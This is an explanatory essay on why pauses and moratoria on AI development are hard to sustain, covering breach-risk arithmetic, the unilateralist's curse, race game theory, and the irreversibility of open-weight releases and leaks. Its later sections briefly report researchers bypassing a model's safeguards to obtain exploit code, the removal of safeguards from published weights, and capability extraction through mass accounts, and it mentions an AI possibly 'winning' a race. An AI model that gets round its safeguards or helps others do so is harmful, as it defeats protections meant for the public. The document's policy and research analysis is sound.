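# Restraint that must be renewed, development that happens once: how time works against pauses and moratoria on AI

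## Why is it said that restraint must be kept up while development happens once?

A pause on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) lasts only as long as the people responsible for it keep choosing it. A laboratory that declines to train a more powerful model this year will face the same choice next year, perhaps with new managers and new competitors. A government that forbids such training has to defend the ban before each new parliament. By contrast, a laboratory that puts a finished model on the internet for anyone to download cannot reverse that decision, because it cannot delete the copies on other people's machines. This difference is behind the common claim that restraint has to succeed every year and against everyone, while development has to succeed only once.

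In this debate, restraint means any deliberate slowing, pausing or banning of a line of technological development. A pause is a halt meant to last until a set date or until a condition is met. A moratorium is a pause set out in a rule, law or agreement. A breach happens when one actor resumes the forbidden work while the restraint is still in force.

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, that make the model work. Anyone who has the weights and suitable chips can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. An open-weight release makes the weights available for anyone to download. Compute means the chips, and the calculations done on them, that developers use to train and run models. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes about AI safety in a personal capacity, points out that the most advanced AI work needs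 large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain. Governments therefore have something physical to control, but they have nothing comparable for published weights.

### Where the idea comes from

Conservationists have a saying that their victories are temporary and their defeats permanent. They usually credit it to David Brower, who led the Sierra Club, an American conservation organisation, from 1952 to 1969, but the attribution is shaky. High Country News, a magazine about the American West, paraphrases him as once saying that no environmental victories are permanent, which is only half of the saying. QuoteProject, a quotation website, attributes a close variant of the whole saying to the Canadian environmentalist David Suzuki, without giving a source. Eyen's *David Brower*, a profile for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes Brower as saying that all he had done in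 his career was slow "the rate at which things get worse". That remark is just as gloomy, but it is about speed, and it leaves room for thinking that slowing things down was worthwhile.

Whoever coined the phrase, the idea was around by 1947. In December of that year, President Harry Truman dedicated Everglades National Park in Florida and said that people must fight for conservation "unceasingly to protect earlier victories", because somebody would always want the resources for private gain (Truman Library, 1947). Earlier in the speech he had announced that the nation had "permanently safeguarded" the area. The two remarks are consistent if permanence is a legal status that people still have to defend. He only implied the other half of the saying, that defeats are permanent, by describing the land as irreplaceable.

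The Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group then fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, described the asymmetry in terms of luck. On 12 October 1984 it bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and members of her cabinet were staying for their party conference. Five people died, but Thatcher survived. Claiming responsibility later that morning, the IRA said it needed to be "lucky once" while its enemies would have to be "lucky always", according to the text printed in the republican newspaper An Phoblacht. The Irish news site The Journal has the same words with different punctuation, so the wording is much better attested than Brower's.

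The IRA also saw that defenders had to keep paying for security. When the Conservatives returned to Brighton in 1988, more than 1,500 police officers guarded the town, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher, IRA Trade Barbs as Tories Meet in Brighton*, and the IRA professed "great delight" in a statement at the cost of the security.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of this argument that does not depend on an adversary. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He reasoned that neglecting a path does not close it for good. Researchers may reach the capability by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding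 may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort suffices. If so, the effort needed to breach a pause would keep shrinking for as long as the rest of science continued.

Bostrom's claim, however, is narrower than "whatever can be built will be built". He allows that the conjecture could be false, either because some possible capability stays out of reach however long people try, or because people never develop some technology that they could have. The conjecture concerns what people eventually attain, and he sets no dates. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. Since a pause is meant to change timing and order, a person could accept the whole conjecture and still favour one.

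### Agreement and endurance

Arguments about AI pauses often conflate the difficulty of getting the United States, China and a handful of companies to hold back at the same time with the difficulty of keeping the pause in place five or fifteen years later. This discussion is about how long a pause lasts, and covers the initial agreement only where it affects that.

The need for others' agreement and the need to keep restraint up can occur separately. Carlsmith describes a developer that "burns a lead" by using its advantage over competitors to slow down and work on safety without falling behind. It needs no one else's agreement, but the slowdown lasts only as long as the lead, which may not be long if everyone is racing. Laboratories that want to publish a safety method together must all consent, but once the method is published they have nothing to keep up.

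An agreement may be hard to keep even where it is fairly easy to reach. Carlsmith works through a simple race between two countries towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Suppose a country believes that the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if it builds such a system first and 60 per cent if its rival does, but only 10 per cent if neither rushes. If it expects the rival to rush, it has good reason to rush too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, it would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction by rushing, and it may well decide that no advantage is worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does.

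On those numbers, mutual restraint could hold without enforcement, but they apply only to a single moment. Carlsmith notes that an actor who does not believe in the risk will rush regardless, and the longer a pause runs, the more changes of leadership there are that could bring such an actor to power.

### What the claim assumes

The claim depends on four assumptions: development cannot be undone, one instance of it is enough, the chance of a breach never falls to zero, and restraint lapses when someone misses a decision. Each assumption can fail, and the following sections test them.

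An open-weight release seems the hardest step to reverse, since the developer cannot recall files that other people have downloaded. A training run seems less so, because the developer can stop it halfway.

Whether one success is enough depends on the goal. With one lucky bomb the IRA could have killed a prime minister, but its aim was to end British rule in Northern Ireland, and it is far from clear that her death would have done that. In AI, the assumption that one success is enough requires something like a point of no return. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, supposes that beyond some level of capability the leader improves so much faster than everyone else that the others stop competing and give in. Crossing such a threshold once would settle the matter, but if there is no threshold, a breach may bring a lead of some months, and the other parties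 still have time to respond.

Breach risk is the chance of a breach in a given period if none has happened before. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* assumes in a footnote that for AI this chance probably stays above some floor or even rises, because the world's compute is growing and more actors are entering the race. This is a conjecture, and it could be wrong in at least two ways.

Restraint could last without constant upkeep if people stopped wanting to breach it. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives the deliberately silly example of eating sand, which the whole world hardly does, without any treaty, because almost nobody has a reason to. If everyone able to build a certain kind of AI came to believe that it would ruin its maker, she argues, they might still build it by mistake, but no deep economic force would push them to. Limits on hardware could also make restraint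 last, because an actor without enough chips cannot train a very large model. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed a "simple if painful" means of checking compliance, in which nobody builds the most advanced chip factories or giant data centres. The post's writer replied that the threshold that matters is one of capability, which some advance other than more compute might reach. Neither could show how likely such an advance is, though the effectiveness of hardware limits depends heavily on it.

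One assumption is that a restraint can end without a breach, through a missed decision. Whether it does depends on what happens by default if nobody acts, and lawmakers can choose that default. High Country News calls wilderness designation the most permanent victory that conservationists can win, and counted 756 areas covering 109 million acres. Once Congress has designated an area, the protection stays until Congress passes another law, so the people who want to build there must win a vote. If a law has an expiry date, the defenders of the restraint must win a vote to keep it.

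### Futile, or useful for a while

People who take the asymmetry seriously draw opposite conclusions from it. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational actor that wants to preserve itself can choose to pause, however dangerous it believes superintelligence to be. Rivals normally keep their agreements because they expect future dealings with each other to be worth more than the gain from cheating. That reason disappears when one of them can win the race outright. Cheating would also be hard to detect, since a forbidden project can look like ordinary software development or safety research until it crosses the threshold to superintelligence.

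For an actor that cannot estimate the chance that its rival is cheating, the writer applies a rule called minimax regret. The actor considers how much worse off each option could leave it than the best choice in hindsight, and picks the option for which that worst gap is smallest. Under this rule it should cheat, because the worst case of pausing is permanent subordination to a rival that cheated, while the worst case of cheating is that others catch it and impose a finite penalty, such as sanctions or military strikes.

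The calculation treats winning as a prize, which understates the cheater's worst case. The same commenter objected that the AI might win instead of any country, in which case the cheater would lose along with everyone else. The writer conceded that the prize would then be a lottery. On Carlsmith's illustrative figures, that lottery would carry an even chance of extinction, a far worse outcome than sanctions for a country that cheated on an honestly pausing rival. So the rule recommends cheating only if the calculation omits the danger that motivated the pause. The writer still did not give way, replying that rivals could not verify each other in any case, that a pause would bring more time for "genuine disagreement" about whether it was working, and that the most reckless actors would be the most likely to break it.

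The opposite conclusion is that a pause need only last long enough to be useful. Carlsmith notes that making AI safe takes time. Even if AI systems come to do most of the safety research, how much time they have still matters, so "even limited or temporary success" at restraint can make a real difference. One objection Grace has heard is roughly that, after all that effort, everyone would "probably just die a few years later". She suspects that people who raise such objections treat any force that is not zero as unlimited, so that a delay that cannot last forever counts as "essentially zero time", though she admits this diagnosis may be unfair.

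As evidence that delays can be long, she cites vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Although the ban ended, it is good evidence against the idea that valuable technology always arrives on schedule. It is much weaker evidence about a race, because nobody stood to gain lasting power over rivals by being first with a strep vaccine.

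The value of a temporary pause also depends on how people use it. Carlsmith warns that shutting down nearly all AI work could block the safety research that the pause was meant to allow time for. He also worries that international restraint might concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He prefers "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence shows the need, and he accepts that a particular pause might do more harm than good.

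If the yearly chance of a breach never falls below some level above zero, a breach is certain to happen eventually, and the LessWrong writer takes this as a reason to think that cooperation cannot last. But the breach could come next spring or in a hundred years, depending on the risk in each year, which the post does not estimate.

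## How quickly does the risk of a breach add up?

Suppose that ten actors, such as governments or companies, could each break a pause on AI development, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year. A single actor then keeps to the pause for a year with a probability of 0.99. If the actors decide independently, the probability that all ten keep to it is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 90 per cent. A second year without a breach needs the same luck again, so two unbroken years have a probability of 0.99 multiplied by itself twenty times. More generally, if N actors each have a yearly breach risk of p, then over T years

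chance of no breach = (1 − p)^(N × T)

In the example, the chance of no breach is about 60 per cent after 5 years and 13 per cent after 20. The 1 per cent risk and the other breach risks in the examples below are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how likely any government or company would be to break an AI pause.

Ten actors with one chance each a year to breach have 200 chances in 20 years, as many as two actors have in a century. Cutting the number of actors able to do the forbidden work from ten to five therefore helps almost exactly as much as halving every actor's risk. Either would raise the chance of 20 years without a breach from 13 to about 37 per cent.

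By the same formula, ten actors have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 20 years only if each one's yearly risk is no more than about 0.05 per cent, or roughly one breach in 1,900 years. A risk that low would be very hard to confirm from experience. If ten actors kept a pause for 20 years, that record would be strong evidence only against yearly risks above about 1.5 per cent each. To show by the same standard that the risk was 0.05 per cent, they would need about 570 years without a breach. Anyone that confident in a pause therefore has to rely on knowing why the actors hold back.

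The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and for every agreement, and that actors decide independently. These illustrative cases show that the results change a great deal when the assumptions fail.

| Illustrative case | No breach in 5 years | No breach in 20 years | No breach ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent actors, each at 1% a year | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Ten actors who always move together, at 1% a year | 95% | 82% | 0% |
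| A constant 5% a year for the whole pause | 77% | 36% | 0% |
| 10% in the first year, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 79% | 69% | 0% |
| Half of agreements never break, half break at 10% a year | 80% | 56% | 50% |
| 10% in the first year, halving every year | 82% | 81% | 81% |

In the last four cases, a pause has a 77 to 82 per cent chance of lasting five years, but its chance of lasting for ever ranges from zero to 81 per cent. Five years without a breach would therefore be weak evidence of which kind of pause it was.

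### When the risk falls

If the yearly risk of a breach stays constant, a breach is certain eventually. But if the risk for the whole pause starts at 10 per cent and halves each year, the pause will probably hold indefinitely. Its chances of getting through each year are 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, which multiply to give about a 0.81 chance that it is never breached.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues analysed this for nuclear war in *The Probability of Nuclear War* (1989), assuming that the yearly probability of war shrinks by some factor each year. They found that if the factor is constant, the probability of a war ever happening stays below 1, whatever the starting probability. It goes to 1 if the yearly risk does not shrink, or if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate. For example, a yearly risk of 10 per cent that falls by a half, then by a quarter, then by an eighth, and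 so on, never gets below about 2.9 per cent, so a breach is eventually certain.

The reduction factor mattered especially in the calculations of Avenhaus and colleagues, as a simple comparison shows. If the first-year risk is 20 per cent instead of 10 but still halves every year, the chance of lasting for ever drops from 81 to 65 per cent. If the first-year risk stays at 10 per cent but shrinks by only a tenth each year, the chance drops further, to 36 per cent.

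Even if the yearly risk of a breach falls towards zero, a breach can still be certain eventually if the risk falls too slowly. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first year, half the first-year risk in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the chance of lasting for ever is zero. But it would take more than 500 years for a breach to become more likely than not, so the certainty of an eventual breach can have almost no practical importance.

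Better detection and the threat of retaliation could lower the risk of a breach during an AI pause, though the LessWrong post on why a pause is impossible assumes that the risk would not fall. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-disk failures, shows that a risk that fades with age and another that grows with age can add up to one that first falls and then rises. In the same way, a pause could become safer as governments learned to monitor it, and then more dangerous as the forbidden work became cheaper.

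### When some agreements are sound

Old pauses might break less often than new ones even if no pause ever became safer. Suppose half of all pauses are sound, meaning nobody will ever breach them, and each of the others has a 10 per cent risk of breaking each year. The average risk in the first year is 5 per cent. After 20 years, all the sound pauses survive but only 12 per cent of the others do, so 56 per cent survive in total, compared with 36 per cent if every pause had a constant risk of 5 per cent a year. A surviving pause is then about 89 per cent likely to be sound, and the average risk among survivors has fallen to about 1.1 per cent a year.

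The same thing happens with disks. If a company pools drive models that have different but constant failure rates, the pool's failure rate seems to start high and then settle down, because the weaker drives fail first. This is a standard result in survival analysis. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) covers the case of two groups with constant rates, where the failure rate of the mixture keeps falling towards that of the safer group. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin (1985) with showing the same effect for populations of individuals who each face a constant risk.

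A long record is therefore good evidence that a pause is sound, but the strength of that evidence depends on how common sound agreements were to begin with. If only one agreement in ten is sound, one that has lasted 20 years is about 48 per cent likely to be sound. An unsound agreement that has lasted 20 years by luck still has a 10 per cent chance of breaking in the next year.

### When breaches come together

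The actors in an AI pause would probably not decide independently, since they would read the same research and watch the same rivals. The study of disks also assumes independence, because its data include only one failure per drive and never the cause. A pause likewise has only one first breach, which makes it hard to tell whether the other actors were about to break the pause too.

Suppose the ten actors always move together, because the same news would convince them all that the danger had passed. There is then one risk of 1 per cent a year instead of ten, and the chance of 20 years without a breach is 82 per cent instead of 13. Correlation therefore makes a first breach less likely, but it also means that all ten actors would resume work at once.

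One breach can also cause others, as it would in Carlsmith's stag hunt. If one of the ten actors breaches and the yearly risk for each of the other nine rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the chance that none of them follows within a year falls from 91 to 13 per cent. If a single breach is fatal, the later ones make no difference. But if the remaining actors could have contained the first breach, the later ones may matter more than the first.

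A suspicion can have the same effect as a breach. Carlsmith warns that when each side assumes its opponents will obviously defect, the assumption can fulfil itself. He adds that cooperation can become more likely the more credibly the parties signal that they will play their part. Governments that come to believe a high estimate of p may therefore raise the risk by acting on it, so estimating p is not quite like estimating how often disks fail.

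### Why the most optimistic judge decides

Actors may breach a pause with the best of intentions as well as out of self-interest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any member could act alone. In one of their examples, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at the American magazine the Progressive believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it, which made the governments' silence ineffective.

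In their model, each member estimates the value of the step with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is negative and each member has a chance p of wrongly estimating it as positive, the chance that at least one of N members acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the formula for the chance of a breach in a single year. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50 per cent with four members and 58 per cent with five.

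Nobody in the model is biased, and the average of the members' estimates tends to get closer to the truth as the group grows. But the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken, and it tends to be further above the truth in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth. The curse is worse when the step is irreversible, because one member's error then binds everyone. If others can undo the step, the mistake wastes effort or leads to a tug-of-war.

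The paper covers repetition only in a brief remark that too many initiatives are likely to go ahead if such situations repeat. For a pause, much depends on how often the actors reconsider from scratch. If four members formed new, independent estimates every year, there would be 20 estimates in five years, and the chance that at least one led to action would be 97 per cent. The chance would be the same for a single actor who reconsidered from scratch every year for 20 years. But if each member stuck to its first estimate, later years would add no risk, because everyone inclined to act would have done so in the first year. Real actors lie somewhere between these cases, and changes of leadership probably bring them closer to forming new estimates every year.

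Time can also improve judgments. If research during the pause halved the typical size of the errors, the chance that one of four members acted in a given year would fall from about 50 to 9 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013 draft) proves that the chance of a mistaken act approaches certainty as the group grows, with one exception. If errors have a maximum size and the step's harm exceeds that maximum, nobody ever takes it. An AI system that everyone could see was ruinous would be such a case.

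A similar problem arises when any one member can spoil a joint effort, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. If a pause continues only with everyone's consent, the party with the lowest opinion of it can end it.

### Should actors defer to the group?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone should make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. They suggest that members can share their information before deciding. If they cannot, each can ask what the step would be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group, and set a stricter threshold for acting. Under the paper's assumptions, the best threshold rises from 0 for one member to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. Members can also defer to a law, a custom or a majority vote while still disagreeing in private. In the example with five members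 and a true value of −1, a majority would wrongly favour the step about 3 per cent of the time, while at least one member would do so 58 per cent of the time.

One criticism is that the curse afflicts only naive people. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that a thoughtful member can work out alone why a favourable estimate may be too high. A member's choice matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others probably had doubts. But if everyone reasoned this way and always held back, inaction would no longer be evidence of doubt. The stable solution is therefore for members who favour the step to act only some of the time. In the post's example of 15 members whose impressions are each 75 per cent accurate, a member with a favourable impression should act about 15 per cent of the time. By the post's formulas, the group then takes a harmful step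 about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if everyone acted on first impressions. A majority vote would err only about 2 per cent of the time.

The post does not dispute the original mathematics, and it accepts a commenter's point that this kind of reasoning is one way to follow the principle of conformity. Whether people reason like this is an empirical question. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too often. They sometimes held back because they did not want sole responsibility for a bad outcome, which reduced the excess action when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. Few actors can train the most advanced AI models, which is somewhat reassuring, but only if those actors agree that the stakes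 are high.

Deference might also suppress too many good actions. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, lists people who did great good without general approval, such as Harriet Tubman and the physician Ignaz Semmelweis. He argues that loyalty, tribalism and the punishment of dissenters already push people to conform. Where particular caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, he thinks that people widely understand the dangers and that well-meaning individuals are a minor factor. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have done good overall in the past. They reply that people may have deferred too much then, with the curse offsetting this, and that the excess of deference may now be weaker, at least in science.

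A commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argued that the curse may be good "until it suddenly isn't", because technology is entering a phase unlike earlier ones. This argument has some force for irreversible steps, because a history of mostly beneficial dissent contains few cases in which one dissenter could have done irreversible harm to everyone. Another commenter objected that people in every age could claim their technology was entering a new phase.

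Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already manage the problem in many fields. A researcher who forwards a doubtful drug candidate does little harm, because later testing exists to catch it. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he says that future AI is all of these. If he is right, the main way to protect a pause is to build the missing institutions, so that an unusually optimistic company has to convince somebody else before it resumes.

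### The time gained before a breach

The chance that a pause eventually fails is a poor measure of its value. If ten independent actors each have a 1 per cent chance of breaching the pause in any year, the overall risk is 9.6 per cent a year, and the first breach comes after about ten years on average. The median is about seven years, because a few long-lived pauses raise the average. Halving each actor's risk would roughly double the average to 20 years, but the chance of an eventual breach would still be 100 per cent.

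Even a short pause can greatly reduce risk if people use it well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two rival countries that stop work on AI capabilities but continue their safety research. In one version of the model, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race at full speed, 27 per cent after a mutual pause of 12 months, and 2.3 per cent after one of 36 months. These figures assume that both countries comply, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. A short pause is also more likely to hold. If each country had a 10 per cent risk of breaching each year, a two-country pause would have an 81 per cent chance of lasting one year but only about a 1.5 per cent chance of lasting 20. The benefits of a pause would still have to be weighed against the harms of delay.

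The formula also counts every breach as the end of the pause, whether a small company resumes training on a few chips or a great power finishes a dangerous system. If the other parties can stop four out of five breaches before they become decisive, the risk of a decisive breach falls from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent per actor, and the chance of getting through 20 years without one rises from 13 to 67 per cent. That holds only if a failed breach does not provoke others and stopping the offender undoes what it did. Stopping an offender that had already published its model weights would not undo the breach.

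## Which steps in AI development cannot be undone?

Only some steps in AI development are irreversible, meaning that no later decision can remove their effects. A government can undo nearly all of a breach of a moratorium by stopping a training run halfway, but it cannot undo an open-weight release by punishing the developer.

| Step | What a later decision can still withdraw | What stays out of reach |
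|---|---|---|
| Offering a model only through the company's servers | All further use of the model | Answers that users already have, including any that rivals train on |
| Keeping a breakthrough inside one laboratory | The model, the files and the project | What the staff remember, and other laboratories' chances of finding the same thing |
| Losing weights to a thief or a leak | Very little, unless only a few known people hold the copies | Every copy the owner cannot find |
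| Publishing a method | Nothing, though readers still need chips to use it | The knowledge itself |
| Open-weight release | The publisher's own download page | Every downloaded copy and every model that people build from one |

### Why nobody can recall published weights

A downloaded model runs without contacting its publisher, so the publisher cannot switch it off. Deleting the original only stops further downloads from that page.

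Anyone who has a model's weights can publish them again. Many developers release weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone redistribute them, so a developer that later changes its mind may have no legal grounds to remove the new copies. Without such a licence, the developer would still have to find each copy and persuade the website hosting it to delete it. If the weights are shared by torrent, users pass pieces of the files directly to one another, so no single website can delete them.

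Users also change the models they download, by training them further on new material, compressing them for smaller machines or converting them to another format. A website can spot an exact copy automatically, because identical files produce the same checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. A converted model has a different checksum, so the site needs another way to recognise it. The publisher also has no list of private copies, so it could never confirm that a recall had worked.

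The best-known early case involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered in 2023 to researchers who applied for access. A week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, and it spread through AI communities, according to The Verge Today's *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said it would keep releasing its tools to approved researchers, Nellis reported in *Meta to continue releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers withdrew another language model, WizardLM-2, about a day after publishing it because, they said, they had missed a required toxicity test. Users had already downloaded the weights and soon put them back online.

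Microsoft had the same problem in 2025 with VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long recordings of up to four speakers. It published the model on 25 August and announced on 5 September that it had removed the code after finding that people were using the model in unintended ways, according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). By then a user had backed up the code and the largest version of the model. Two days after Microsoft removed the code, the user promised unofficial code for training the model further, according to PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a page in an index of Python software. Microsoft said it would keep its own repository disabled until it was confident that misuse was no longer possible, but it could never ensure this for the copies.

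The copies kept multiplying on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. By the summer of 2026, a user's collection, *vibevoice-models*, listed a preserved copy of the large model, and *VibeVoice CoreAI* offered a compressed version for Apple computers. Another user had made a copy from someone else's re-upload. The keeper of the collection claimed that the copies preserved Microsoft's safeguards, including a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark and a log of requests, but Microsoft cannot log requests to a model running on somebody else's computer.

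Also in the summer of 2026, Microsoft's image model Mage-Flow disappeared from Hugging Face, and a user, M-vdBerg, posted an unmodified copy. M-vdBerg offers in *Mage-Flow* to remove it if a rights holder asks, so removing even this one copy depends on the user keeping that promise.

Announcing a removal in advance can prompt people to make more copies. In May 2025, Civitai, a website for sharing image models, said it would ban models that imitate real people. Its users organised to archive these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where 404 Media reported 5,000 such models.

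These cases probably make recall look slightly harder than it is, because nobody writes about a withdrawn model that no one had copied. But a model at the frontier would certainly attract copiers. Hardware is a more serious obstacle for them. Mage-Flow needs only about 20 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many expensive chips, so a government that could not find the copied files might still find the people running those models on a large scale. This obstacle shrinks as models become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on consumer graphics cards match the best models from a year or less before.

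Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Researchers have made some progress towards safeguards that last. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data, so their models never learned the material. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and developers cannot apply the method to a model they have already published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a later survey by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, still treats the field as a set of unsolved problems.

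### How soon a capability becomes permanent

Companies that keep their models on their own servers usually reach a new capability first. The time open-weight models take to match it is a rough measure of how long anyone can still withdraw that capability.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. It combined many tests into a single score and, for each day, measured the time since no model had been significantly better than the best open model then available. In April, for example, the open model Kimi K2.6 scored about 152, close to the 153 that the closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier. The closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored about 159.

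The four-month figure is based on counting an open model as having caught up if its score is statistically close. If its estimated score must be higher, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies do not always release their best models.

Open models' estimated lag behind closed ones is somewhat longer for hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models, which is compatible with a lag of a few months when progress is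 fast. AISI warned that the shorter lag gives defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

These estimates suggest that a capability that first appears on a company's servers will be permanently available to everyone roughly four to seven months later. If a pause stopped only the leading companies, open models would therefore reach the leaders' level in about half a year. If it also stopped the developers of open models before then, a few companies would still control the newest capabilities and could withdraw them.

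The lag could also change quickly, since it depends on companies' choices. A leading company could eliminate it by releasing the weights of its best model. A government could lengthen it by banning open-weight releases above a certain capability level, although the ban would not bind developers abroad.

A leaked model usually matters less as better ones are released. LLaMA was among the best models of its day, but anyone can now download far better ones. If a pause stopped the development of more capable models, a model that leaked at the start would remain among the most capable in the world until the pause ended, so the leak would do more damage.

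### Models that stay on a company's servers

Users of a server-only model send it requests over the internet and receive answers, but never hold the weights. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs to read its own*, the company can monitor use, block misuse and cut off access, but loses these powers when it publishes the weights.

Anthropic had to use the last of these powers in June 2026. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either product, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended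 both for all customers. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Ordinary users went without the model for 19 days, which Bove (2026) rounds to two weeks in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The episode shows that withdrawal works when one company controls all the copies, since a single order took the model away from everyone. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the exploit code. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, whose predecessor K2.6 anyone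 can download. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the suspension removed little that people could not get elsewhere. Withdrawal is useful mainly for capabilities that no open model has.

Models that stay on their developer's servers are not completely secure either. In April, Fortune (2026) described reports that a group had been using Claude Mythos Preview without permission since its release. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies and said it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. But access to a model does not include its weights, so Anthropic could still cut the group off.

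Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, is harder to reverse. Anthropic accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities through networks of mass accounts, according to *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code* (2026), a summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor. If the accusation is true, Anthropic can close the accounts but cannot take back the answers or remove the abilities that other models have learned from them.

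How far a theft of model weights could be undone depends on the thief. A thief who posts the files online has in effect made an open-weight release. An intelligence service would have good reason to keep them secret, so there might be only a few copies. A later agreement could require it to destroy them, but the other parties would have to trust its claim that none were left.

### Published methods and secrets kept in one laboratory

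Nobody can make people forget a method once it is published. Governments that had kept the hydrogen bomb's mechanism secret found this out when the Progressive published it. To use a published training method, though, people still need data, skilled staff and chips. Limits on compute can therefore make the method much less useful, unless it reduces the compute needed. A method that does so would permanently weaken every limit on compute worldwide.

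A laboratory can also disclose methods by accident. According to the same OECD summary, Anthropic leaked about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code, through a packaging error in 2026. The leak exposed proprietary technology and internal plans, which Anthropic could not make secret again.

A breakthrough that stays inside one laboratory is much easier to reverse, because the laboratory can lock it away. According to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*, OpenAI says it has mothballed the unreleased model, never meant for the public, that was used in the 2026 attack. Mothballing the model did not undo the attack. The staff behind a breakthrough also remember how they did it and may move to other companies, and competitors may make the same discovery independently, so a laboratory cannot know how long secrecy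 will delay the spread of its breakthrough.

### Destroying weights to move the starting point back

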